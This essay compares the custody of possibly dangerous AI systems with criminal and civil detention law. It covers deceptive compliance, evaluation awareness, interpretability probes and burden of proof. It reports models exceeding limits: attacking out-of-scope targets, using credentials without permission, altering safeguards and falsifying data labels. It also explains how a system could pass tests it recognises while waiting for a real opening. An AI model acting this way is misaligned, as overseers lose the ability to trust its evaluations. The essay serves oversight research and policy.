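Researchers have also had to withdraw a more alarming finding, that good behaviour in treatment was a warning sign in psychopathic patients. Seto and Barbaree had found that sex offenders in Ontario who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were almost four times more likely than other offenders to commit a serious new offence. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer and used fuller records from a national police database. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment no longer predicted it in either direction.

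This corrected result is less dramatic than the original, but it fits the last row of the table. If behaviour in treatment has no relation to later offending, a therapist should not treat it as a sign of either safety or danger. The Canadian and Massachusetts findings conflict on whether manipulative prisoners fool parole boards, and the Massachusetts and Ontario studies cover only sex offenders, so the three studies are weak evidence for any general claim about dangerous detainees. They do give custodians a reason to test whether good conduct predicts later behaviour before relying on it.

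### Usman Khan

On 29 November 2019 Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist who had been out of prison for eleven months, killed Saskia Jones and Jack Merritt at an event on prisoner education at Fishmongers' Hall in London. A Court of Appeal ruling had made his release automatic, and the Parole Board had no say in it, according to BBC News' *Fishmongers' Hall*. The case is relevant here because of how the authorities interpreted his behaviour after his release.

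The authorities had plenty of evidence against Khan before his release. The Chief Coroner's *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2021), written by the judge who heard the inquests, describes prison intelligence that consistently showed him to be a leading extremist who bullied and radicalised other prisoners. In April 2018 a prison psychologist concluded that he remained strongly committed to extremism and posed a high risk. Shortly before he left prison, one piece of intelligence indicated that he meant to return to his old ways, and another that he meant to carry out an attack. The jury heard that nobody passed this intelligence to the people who managed him in the community, according to *Fishmongers Hall inquest comes to a conclusion* (2021), a summary by the barristers' chambers No5.

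Those people saw a polite man who kept to the conditions of his release, wore a GPS tag and avoided his old associates. They gradually relaxed his curfew. In May 2019 his probation officer and a line manager informally lowered his risk rating from "very high" to "high", without the full assessment this required. Later that year the same officer, who had little experience of terrorist offenders, drafted a new assessment suggesting that Khan's risk had fallen markedly. The officer also gave him permission to travel alone to London for the event.

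The prison authorities called the danger "deceptive compliance". Khan knew that a breach could send him back to prison, and a man planning an attack had at least as much reason to avoid that as a man who had reformed. A year of compliance was therefore nearly as probable if he was dangerous as if he was safe. The psychologist who assessed him in 2018 similarly distinguished the absence of bad behaviour from evidence of good behaviour, and Khan's compliance showed the former. His probation officer counted his involvement in the education programme as a positive influence, unaware that he was doing no work for it.

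Better evidence was available. Khan repeatedly told probation officers that he had wanted to set up a mosque or a religious school, although he had pleaded guilty on the basis that he was setting up a militant training camp. He also said he had stood up to extremists in prison, where he had in fact been one of their leading figures. His supervisors could have checked both stories against the records. His probation officer gave the lies very little weight, and a specialist counter-terrorism officer testified that they were unimportant. The jury blamed a "blind spot" that came from Khan's image as a "poster boy".

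Khan's case shows that an offender can comply and still be extremely dangerous, but it does not show how often this happens. Some of his compliance may have been sincere. He began buying equipment only nine days before the attack, and bought most of it the day before. He had lost a mentor and become increasingly isolated in the preceding months, and the Chief Coroner's report leaves open whether losing the mentor helped to form his intention. Inquests, like inquiries into escapes, also leave out the cases that went well, and the judge noted that he had seen offenders benefit greatly from the same programme.

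### How well AI systems recognise tests

Researchers have tried to measure directly how well AI systems recognise that someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. The simplest method is to count how often a test is mentioned in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

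Newer models still often mention evaluation in their reasoning. In tests that Apollo ran for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being evaluated significantly more than its predecessors. These rates depend heavily on the test, so comparing them between companies would mean little.

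Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention evaluation less than 1% of the time, though they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware. Anthropic likewise says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's evaluation awareness is significant and not always verbalised. Even when a model does mention a test, that does not show that the awareness changed its behaviour. OpenAI tries to identify cases where awareness did change behaviour by having another model read the reasoning, but concedes that this judgement cannot establish that awareness was the cause.

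Li and colleagues instead collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models directly which were which. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

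The researchers treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, but it could hide its awareness by getting some answers wrong on purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this. The choice of material also affects the result. The real-use records came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic, and which model had produced a record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed.

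A score of 0.89 also does not measure how a dangerous system would use the ability. Such a system can behave well whenever it has any suspicion of a test, and wait for a situation that is unmistakably real. If it recognises half of all reviews and always passes those, while passing 20% of the rest, it passes 60% overall, and one pass lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 6.6%. If it recognises 80% of reviews, one pass lowers the probability only to 8.9%. Awareness that is far from perfect can therefore remove most of the value of a pass.

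Apollo drew much the same conclusion about Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, said that because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 similarly reports better scores on most measures of alignment, along with "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

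### Evidence that is harder to feign

Bad behaviour is more reliable evidence than good behaviour, because a dangerous detainee who wants to get out has no reason to fake bad behaviour. If 5% of dangerous detainees and only 0.1% of safe ones attempt serious harm in a given period, the likelihood ratio for an attempt is 50. If the probability that a detainee is dangerous starts at 10%, a single attempt raises it to about 85%, while a period without an attempt lowers it only to about 9.6%.

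Misbehaviour is strong evidence that a detainee is dangerous only if safe detainees hardly ever misbehave in the same way. Minor infractions don't meet this condition, because a safe prisoner may break rules out of anger at unjust confinement, and his disciplinary record will then look much like a dangerous man's. An AI system that thinks it is in a simulation may also do things it would never do to real people, much as an actor will fire a prop gun at a colleague.

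The UK's AI Security Institute encountered this problem in its simulated hacking tests of Astra. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Many of the attacks seem to have depended on ambiguous rules. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. The institute said the results would be notably weaker evidence of what Astra would do in reality if it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake.

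However, the institute added that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before exceeding their limits. A detainee that harms people because it thinks they are simulated is dangerous whatever its intentions. Believing that a situation is fake is a good excuse only if the detainee is reliably right about it, which a custodian can check by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

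A detainee's conduct is more informative when it does not know it is being observed, because it is not performing for an examiner. OpenAI came close to this by replaying 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the new model take the next turn, while another model simulated the software's responses. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, against 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Examples included using a secret credential without permission and altering a safeguard to push through an unreviewed change.

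The replays were hard, but not impossible, to distinguish from real traffic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from an original and its replay, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This counts in Astra's favour, but it does not rule out awareness that neither model wrote down.

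Any such exercise can miss rare events. The monitors found no case of Astra acting on a broader harmful plan in 54,218 tasks, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000, and a system in wide use would complete 18,000 tasks very quickly. The calculation also assumes that the replayed tasks resemble the occasions on which a dangerous system would choose to act. A system waiting for an exceptional opportunity may not find one in ordinary office work.

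A capable detainee can also adapt to the policy of secret observation, even if it never detects an observer. As a released terrorist, Khan must have expected some surveillance. MI5 (Britain's domestic security service) and the police were running a priority investigation into him and found no significant suspicious activity. If a system assumes someone may always be watching, it will behave well everywhere, which protects the public while the assumption lasts. But the custodian learns nothing about what the system would do once it was sure nobody could stop it.

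There is also a moral objection to secret tests if the detainee is a moral patient. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind secretly places Emma in virtual situations to see what she does, which is hard to do without deceiving her. The objection is weaker if the detainee agrees in advance to tests at unannounced times, as some employees agree to random drug tests. A safe detainee might well agree, because passing tests it can recognise does so little to get it released. But consent given to escape confinement is hardly free, and the custodian would still have to keep each test secret.

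A third kind of evidence comes from inside the detainee, as in a drug test. After Khan's death, toxicologists found that he had recently used cocaine, which nobody supervising him had known. His good manners would not have changed the result of a blood test, and a positive result could have returned him to prison. The Chief Coroner's report recommended considering wider random testing for this reason. The test would have shown that he was breaking his conditions, but not that he planned to kill anyone.

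Developers can examine an AI system far more closely than a laboratory can examine a prisoner. They can record its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and train a simple classifier called a probe to find patterns in them. Li and colleagues cite research that used probes to detect evaluation awareness in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Other teams suppressed or strengthened the patterns associated with awareness, which changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Anthropic used such methods on Mythos 5 and reported that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. This would be hard to establish from conduct alone, since the same actions could have been honest mistakes.

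These methods matter more now because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the written reasoning of its newest model is a less reliable guide to misconduct than that of the previous one. But the reliability of the methods themselves is hard to establish. Researchers can train a probe for evaluation awareness on examples they know to be tests, but to train one for dangerous intentions they would need examples of models they know to have such intentions. Artificial examples may not resemble a system that developed those intentions unprompted. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may also change other aspects of its behaviour, so the custodian may end up assessing a different system from the one it would release. Outside examiners usually cannot use any of these methods on commercial models, because developers keep the weights private, so the public has to rely on the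 custodian's own account of the results.

### Whether anything could clear the detainee

If a custodian who suspects feigning counts bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of cunning, nothing the detainee does can help its case, and the belief that it is dangerous becomes unfalsifiable. A prisoner whom a psychologist has labelled manipulative may already face something like this, because staff can take any courtesy as further manipulation.

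Under Bayes' rule, if failing a review would raise the custodian's probability that a detainee is dangerous, passing must lower it, even if only slightly. This is because the probability before the review must equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with skilled feigners, 94.5% of detainees pass, which lowers their probability of danger to 9.5%, and 5.5% fail, which raises it to 18%. The weighted average is the original 10%. A custodian who believes that a pass is no evidence must therefore believe the same of a failure, and should stop holding reviews.

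A custodian could reasonably count a pass against a detainee if dangerous detainees passed more often than safe ones, as Seto and Barbaree's first result seemed to show. But a failure would then have to count in the detainee's favour, which few custodians would accept. Whether dangerous detainees pass more often is also an empirical question, and in the Ontario case the pattern disappeared when the researchers obtained better data. A fair procedure would require the custodian to state before the review how often it expects dangerous and safe detainees to pass, and on what evidence, so that it could not decide afterwards to treat good behaviour as a sign of danger.

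That rule would not free many safe detainees if the feigners are skilled. The belief in danger would be falsifiable in principle, but only dozens of perfect reviews would change it much. The custodian would therefore rely almost entirely on the prior probability. Prison services can at least estimate one from the records of people they have released. Developers have hardly any comparable record for advanced AI systems, and the models change so quickly that last year's record may not apply to this year's system. The prior for an AI system is therefore largely a judgement, often made by the company that built it.

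Doubt about the tests does not justify a high prior probability that the detainee is dangerous. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness and relied too much on evaluators from the same family of models. The essay says that some of the verdicts are therefore more confident than the methods warrant, but that this does not show the model to be unsafe. A custodian that discovers a test was worthless should return to the probability it held before the test. The detainee's skill at recognising tests is not in itself a good reason to think it dangerous.

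## Who must prove danger or safety, and how firmly

A custodian whose tests reveal little must still decide whether to hold the detainee or release it. Courts face the same problem when evidence about future danger is thin, and they use two rules to deal with it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. Together the rules divide the risk of error between the detainee and the public, and people have long argued about what division is fair.

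### Moving the risk onto a known offender

In 1981 Jean Floud and Warren Young wrote the Floud Report for the Howard League for Penal Reform, a British charity. They argued that a court could justly hold an offender for longer than usual to protect the public, shifting the risk of error from unknown future victims to the offender, if four conditions were met. The offender must threaten grave harm, be at fault, and have caused or risked grave harm before, and there must be no less restrictive way of dealing with him. Bottoms and Brownsword (1982) set out and then attack these conditions in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*.

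Bottoms and Brownsword applied the conditions to quarantine. Someone who carries a deadly disease is not at fault and may never have harmed anybody, so the conditions would forbid a quarantine that most people accept. Floud and Young's second principle was that people have a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions. An offender can lose that presumption through his own conduct, but a carrier keeps it, so this principle doesn't explain why quarantine is acceptable either. According to Bottoms and Brownsword, Floud and Young's report avoided the contradiction only by limiting the first principle to preventive sentencing.

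An AI system that has harmed nobody is more like the carrier than the offender. Emma, the innocent brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, might meet the first and last of the four conditions but not the other two, so Floud and Young's argument gives OpenMind no reason to hold her. The presumption of harmless intentions has some factual support for humans, because most people never seriously injure anyone, and there is no such record for advanced AI systems. One could deny Emma the presumption for that reason, but OpenMind would then be ignorant of her intentions, and its ignorance would not be evidence that they are harmful.

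Bottoms and Brownsword take their approach from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a government must treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, and that only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. They think the offender's certain loss of freedom under protective sentencing outweighs the public's possible loss of safety. This test does not depend on intent, so it can cover a disease carrier, an offender or a machine. Its weakness is that it ignores the size of the losses. A 10% chance of a thousand deaths is surely worse than the certain detention of one person for a week.

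Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, also argues that the community should bear most of the risk of error. She imagines 400 violent offenders due for release, three-quarters of whom will offend again. If the state holds them all, it imprisons 100 people who would not have reoffended. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz has suggested that this need not worry us too much, since criminal trials also convict some innocent people. Meyerson answers with a case invented by Charles Nesson. Of 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard, one hides in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard, and the only witness is too far away to tell who hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but a court could not convict him on that figure, because it contains nothing about him in particular.

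Meyerson thinks predictions of reoffending have the same defect. A scoring scale places an offender in a group and gives that group's past reoffending rate, and a psychiatrist who relies on experience does the same thing less openly.

This objection is weaker against some of the evidence about AI systems. A developer can run one model many times in the same situation, so if it falsifies data in 36 of 100 runs, that rate describes the model itself and not a group of similar ones. The objection still applies to a custodian who confines a new system because other capable systems have caused trouble.

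On the other side, Miller and Morris (1987) would let officials use predictions even if they had to detain three people to be sure of preventing one violent crime. In *Predictions of Dangerousness*, they point out that bail, sentencing and parole already depend on predictions, and that pretending otherwise leaves those predictions unexamined. But they would not let a prediction increase a punishment beyond what the offender would deserve without it. Moore likewise writes in *Purblind Justice* that even the most enthusiastic advocates of prediction would not impose criminal sanctions without an offence.

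The strongest defences of prediction in criminal justice therefore assume that the detainee has done something to deserve punishment. A system that has done nothing deserves none, so under Miller and Morris's limit a prediction of danger could not justify confining it. Custodians who want to confine such a system have to look to civil detention instead.

### Where American courts have put the burden

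Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when he was arrested in December 1975 for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong a state's proof must be before it commits someone.

The Court described a standard of proof as a way of allocating the risk of error. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff must show only that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), so the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society takes almost all of the risk. For civil commitment, the Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. It rejected the lower standard because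 a mistaken commitment can injure the individual much more than mistakenly refusing to commit someone would harm the state.

The Court had three main reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard. Doctors, family and friends keep observing a patient, so they have continuous opportunities to correct a mistake. And a sick person whom a court wrongly frees also suffers, because the illness goes untreated. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the decision, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature.

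That criticism has some force. If diagnosis is unreliable, more healthy people will end up in hospital, which is normally a reason for more protection. The Court could accept less protection because it expected commitment to help the patient and later observation to expose mistakes. Neither expectation applies easily to AI systems. Suspending a system does not treat it. Alexander and Simon suggest that mandatory retraining might serve as the equivalent of psychiatric treatment, though they expect it to be controversial. Later observation will expose few mistakes if dangerous systems can behave as well as safe ones.

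Pre-trial detention departs from the usual rule in a different way, since the state may hold someone no court has convicted. *United States v. Salerno* (1987) concerned the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family, whom the government had detained before trial, relying largely on wiretapped conversations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law that allowed this, partly because it required the government to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing where the defendant could call and question witnesses. The law also covered only serious charges, and the right to a speedy trial limited how long detention could last. The Court listed earlier exceptions, including the detention of enemy aliens in wartime and of dangerous foreign residents awaiting deportation hearings.

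The detainee in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. United States* (1983) had to prove that he was safe to release. Michael Jones had tried to steal a jacket, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. A court in the District of Columbia found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a mental hospital. To get out, he had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. He was still fighting his commitment after more than a year.

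The majority thought it fair to put the burden on him because he had raised the insanity defence himself and the verdict established that he had committed a criminal act. Proof of that act removed the worry, important in *Addington*, that a court might commit someone for merely odd behaviour. The majority also held that a crime against property was enough to indicate danger, and that judges should defer to legislatures where the science is uncertain.

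Justice Brennan, writing for three dissenters, said the rule made Jones bear "the lion's share of the risk" for as long as he stayed in hospital. He cited research suggesting that even the best attempts to identify dangerous people were wrong about two-thirds of the time, nearly always because they predicted violence that did not happen. He also argued that confinement can make safety impossible to prove. A long-term patient cannot afford independent experts, and while he takes drugs that keep him calm, he cannot show how he would behave without them. At Jones's first hearing, the government's witness had complained that Jones took little part in ward activities. Brennan thought this unsurprising given how much medication Jones was taking.

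Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Terry Foucha had also won an insanity acquittal, on charges of burglary and firing a gun, but had since recovered from what was probably a drug-induced psychosis. A doctor told the state court that Foucha had an antisocial personality, which is not a mental illness, and had got into several fights. When asked whether Foucha would be dangerous, the doctor said only that he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was safe. That was enough to keep Foucha in hospital under Louisiana law, which required him to prove he was not dangerous. The Court reversed because the state had not had to prove anything, and because Foucha's recovery had removed the justification for treating him like Jones.

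In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) considered the case of an American citizen whom the government was holding as an enemy combatant. Justice O'Connor and three other justices thought he was entitled to know the factual basis for his detention and to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker. To limit the demands on the military during a war, they would have let the government use hearsay and presumed its evidence correct, as long as the detainee had a fair chance to rebut it. The government would have had to produce credible evidence before the burden could pass to the detainee.

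Each of these departures depends on a fact about the detainee or the circumstances. Jones had committed a crime and pleaded insanity, Salerno faced serious charges and would soon be tried, and Hamdi's case arose from a war. A newly trained AI system may fit none of these descriptions. An agent that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face is closer to Jones, because it did something that would be a crime if a person did it. But unlike Jones, it did not choose a defence that would lead to its confinement, and no court has heard its side.

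### How probable danger must be

The choice of a standard can be made more precise with a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the detainee is dangerous, W the cost of wrongfully confining a safe detainee, and H the cost of wrongfully releasing a dangerous one. Confinement causes a loss only if the detainee is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Release causes a loss only if the detainee is dangerous, so its expected cost is pH. Confinement therefore has the lower expected cost when

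pH > (1 − p)W

and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = W/(W + H)

A custodian who wants to minimise expected harm should confine the detainee if the probability that it is dangerous, p, is above a threshold, p*, and release it if p is below. When the harm from wrongful confinement (W) equals the harm from wrongful release (H), p* is 50%, which matches the preponderance standard. If wrongful confinement is three times as bad as wrongful release (W = 3H), p* is 75%. If wrongful release is a thousand times as bad as wrongful confinement (H = 1,000W), p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

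Lawyers sometimes put clear and convincing evidence at around 75%, though courts usually avoid giving a number. At that figure, *Addington* treats a wrongful commitment as about three times as bad as a wrongful release. Miller and Morris have a lower threshold. Detaining three people to prevent one violent crime means acting on a probability of one in three, which makes sense only if the crime is at least twice as bad as a needless detention. They can accept that more easily than Meyerson because their limit ensures that each detainee deserves the prison time anyway, which reduces W.

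Meyerson would reject the formula because it treats the loss of liberty as one harm to weigh against others. She thinks the values behind liberty take priority over public protection and that a custodian can't simply balance the two. Making W very large would partly accommodate her view, but the threshold would still fall if H grew large enough. Meyerson has to address that case too, and she accepts that the state may restrict liberty to protect the public in some exceptional circumstances.

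For AI systems, even W is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the system is a moral patient, and we ignore lost revenue and inconvenience to users, the expected loss from wrongful confinement is a tenth of what it would be for a being that certainly has interests. If W = 3H for such a being, the threshold falls from 75% to 23% for the AI system. Suspension may reduce W further. Alexander and Simon argue that a suspended system suffers nothing and gives up no future opportunities. That seems too strong, since the people it worked with may die and its projects may become pointless while it is off. Alexander and Simon agree that permanent suspension amounts to deletion, so W depends on the chance that someone will restart the system.

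The state can also meet a high standard of proof while showing only a low probability of harm. In Addington's case, two psychiatrists testified that he was *probably* dangerous. A jury could be 75% sure that this was true and still be well short of 75% sure that he would hurt anyone. A legislature could even define a dangerous AI system as one with at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The state would then have to prove only that small chance, however demanding the standard of proof. Any rule on AI confinement therefore has to specify both how much danger the state must prove and how firmly.

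Low thresholds also invite overuse. *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes a fear that courts which openly admit predictions of danger will come to rely on them too much, and that this may be worse than the hypocrisy of denying that danger matters. Bottoms and Brownsword made a similar objection to the Floud Report, which treated public fear as part of what turns a risk into a danger. They thought this could justify mass detention based on irrational fear. A threshold of 0.1% makes confinement based on such fear easier to justify, since few people could rule out a one-in-a-thousand danger from a system they do not understand. How far a custodian may rely on a very large estimate of H is a question of proportionality.

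### When the evidence barely moves the probability

A release threshold of 0.1% requires a lot of evidence from a detainee who starts with a 10% probability of being dangerous. In the example of the 1,000 detainees, if dangerous detainees feign badly and pass only 20% of reviews, three passes lower the probability to 0.104% and a fourth lowers it to 0.02%, so the detainee qualifies for release after four. If dangerous detainees pass 90% of reviews, the detainee needs 88 passes.

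A safe detainee passes 95% of reviews, and so has an 81% chance of passing 4 in a row but only a 1% chance of passing 88. In a group of poor deceivers, where 4 passes are needed, about 733 of the 900 safe detainees would get out at the first attempt. In a group of capable deceivers, where 88 are needed, about 10 would. Jones could ask for a hearing every six months, and at that rate 88 reviews would take 44 years. If the custodian instead allowed some failures and counted them as evidence of danger, one failure would cancel out about 13 passes, and a safe detainee would need roughly 280 reviews on average.

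The state does no better if it has to prove danger. With a threshold of 75%, it would need two consecutive failed reviews to justify holding a poor deceiver, which is not hard to get when dangerous detainees in that group fail 80% of reviews. It would need five to justify holding a capable deceiver, but a dangerous detainee in that group fails only one review in ten, so the chance of five failures in a row is one in 100,000.

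After a single review, each detainee in the capable group has either a 9.5% or an 18% probability of being dangerous. If the state must show a 75% probability of danger to keep someone in custody, all 1,000 go free, including the 100 who are dangerous. If each detainee must show a 99.9% probability of being safe to be released, all 1,000 stay in custody, including the 900 who are safe. Under either rule, the burden and standard of proof decide every case, regardless of the detainee's review result.

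A custodian who already has a probability of danger needs only a threshold to compare it with. The burden of proof matters because courts seldom have such a number, and because it determines who suffers when evidence is missing. Foucha's doctor could not say whether Foucha was dangerous or safe. Louisiana counted that uncertainty against Foucha, but the Supreme Court counted it against the state. Apollo left a similar uncertainty about Astra when it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

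### The errors that nobody sees

A custodian could set the burden of proof more sensibly if it knew how often it was wrong, but wrongful confinements seldom come to light. When a safe detainee does no harm in custody, the custodian can take that as a sign that custody is working. Officials get the blame only for wrongful releases, so they have a reason to keep lowering the threshold for confinement, and each reduction makes their record of visible mistakes look better.

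Researchers had a rare chance to look for wrongful confinements after the Supreme Court's decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a sentence for assault in New York when a prison physician certified him as insane. When the sentence ended, the state kept him in custody under procedures that gave him less protection than other people facing commitment received. As Brennan recounts in his dissent in *Jones*, the Court held that the state could not treat Baxstrom differently from those people once he had served his sentence. New York then had to move nearly a thousand patients in the same position from its high-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals.

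In *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974), the sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients moved under the court's order. Over about four years, roughly one in five assaulted somebody, and fewer than 3% had to return to a high-security hospital. Most of the people the state had held as too dangerous for an ordinary hospital were not too dangerous for one, or at least no longer were. Nobody would have found this out without the court's order, because the patients would have stayed where they were.

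The study gave New York a figure to argue about, but it doesn't show that the original decisions were all wrong. Many patients were middle-aged after long confinement, and some may have been much more dangerous when they arrived. Ordinary hospitals also continued to supervise many of them, so the study didn't test complete freedom. If one in five was dangerous, holding them all would still minimise expected harm for anyone who thought a wrongful release more than four times as bad as a wrongful confinement.

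According to Bottoms and Brownsword, Floud and Young resisted such figures by distinguishing actual false positives, detainees who would not have offended again, from dispositional ones, detainees who were not dangerous. Floud and Young thought that if the judgment that someone was dangerous was sound, it was not crucial whether he would have reoffended. This is partly right, since a drunk driver who gets home safely was still dangerous. But custodians who reason this way about every released detainee who does no harm can never discover that they have been holding the wrong people.

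AI developers could not easily repeat the New York experiment. The patients were different people, so releasing them tested the hospitals' judgment hundreds of separate times. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, and if one copy is waiting for an opportunity to do harm, the others probably are too. Releasing them would be closer to a single test, and a failure would do much more harm. But a developer can rerun a model many times from the same state to examine its disposition, which no hospital could do with a patient. These reruns could reveal some wrongful confinements without a release, provided the model did not recognise the test.

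### Requiring the system to prove that it is safe

A custodian could require the AI system to prove that it is safe. The best argument for this is that the public did not choose the risk and cannot look inside the system, whereas the system may know more about its own goals than anyone else. Bearing the burden of proof gives the system a reason to disclose what it knows. If wrongful release could kill a great many people, it may also seem reasonable to count doubt against release.

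But most of the reasons that supported this burden in Jones's case don't apply to an untested system. It has not committed a proven crime or asked anyone to excuse it. It may not know its own dispositions well either, since training gave it goals that nobody wrote down. The calculation above shows that nearly all safe systems in a population with capable deceivers would stay confined, however honestly they behaved. Brennan's point about medication applies even more strongly to suspension, because a system that is not running cannot do anything to show that it is safe.

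This burden would also favour more persuasive systems, whether or not they were safe, if a system could win its release by arguing for it. Having someone else argue the case would reduce this advantage. Alexander and Simon propose that each system should name an agent in advance, human or AI, to represent it while it is suspended. The agent could present existing evidence without the system's help, but could not supply any that was missing.

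### Requiring the state to prove danger at every review

Alexander and Simon suggest that it "may be reasonable" to put the burden on the government instead, at least when it wants to continue a suspension. The government might have to review recent alignment technology and show that none of it would fix the system without harming its autonomy. They also suggest that the law could require the government to spend a certain amount each year on finding ways to return suspended systems to society.

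This goes further than much of the law on human detention. In the District of Columbia at the time of *Jones*, the state had to prove its case to commit an ordinary patient, but a patient who later asked a court for release had to prove that the grounds for commitment no longer applied. There is a good reason to keep the burden on the state at later reviews of a suspended AI system. Unlike a patient, whose condition may change between hearings, a suspended system stays the same. Only the custodian's knowledge and tools can change, and only the custodian can report on them. Requiring it to report would also prevent a temporary suspension from becoming permanent through neglect.

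The main argument against placing the burden of proof on the state is that it may be unable to prove that the most dangerous systems are dangerous. If the state must establish danger with 75% confidence, systems that are good at deception will almost always be released. Legislators could lower the degree of danger that the state must prove, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would be so easy to show that the burden would protect hardly any systems from confinement.

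Alexander and Simon's version partly avoids this problem, because the government would have to prove something about its own technology. Even if it could not tell whether the system was dangerous, it could show, for example, that the available retraining methods had failed on similar systems. However, this assumes that the original suspension was justified. In their scheme, a trusted AI system without personhood would trigger a temporary suspension when certain indicators of risk appeared, and a board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. If the indicators were weak, the government could keep proving that it was unable to fix a fault the system never had. A fair rule would also make the government justify again its claim that the fault exists, especially if its tests had improved.

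*Salerno* suggests a time limit as another safeguard. The government could hold a system on moderate evidence for a few months while investigating, and would need stronger evidence to hold it longer. A time limit works for criminal suspects because a trial settles the matter, but it would work for AI systems only if investigators could expect to learn something in the time allowed.

### Requiring the developer to prove safety first

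A third possibility is to make the developer prove that a system is safe before building or running it. The developer creates the risk, expects to profit from the system and has better access to it than any outsider. If the developer cannot prove safety before the system exists, the company and its would-be customers bear the loss, and leaving the system unbuilt harms no moral patient. This fits Bradley and Saad's argument that a developer has little claim to self-defence against a danger it knowingly created.

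Other industries already work this way. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to have a regulator accept their safety case before they could operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation or product is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, adapts the idea to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

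Some developers have started to produce arguments of this kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, though not completely negligible, partly because the model had limited ability to carry out complicated sabotage undetected. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Nobody had the offshore regulator's legal power to reject the case and stop the model from running.

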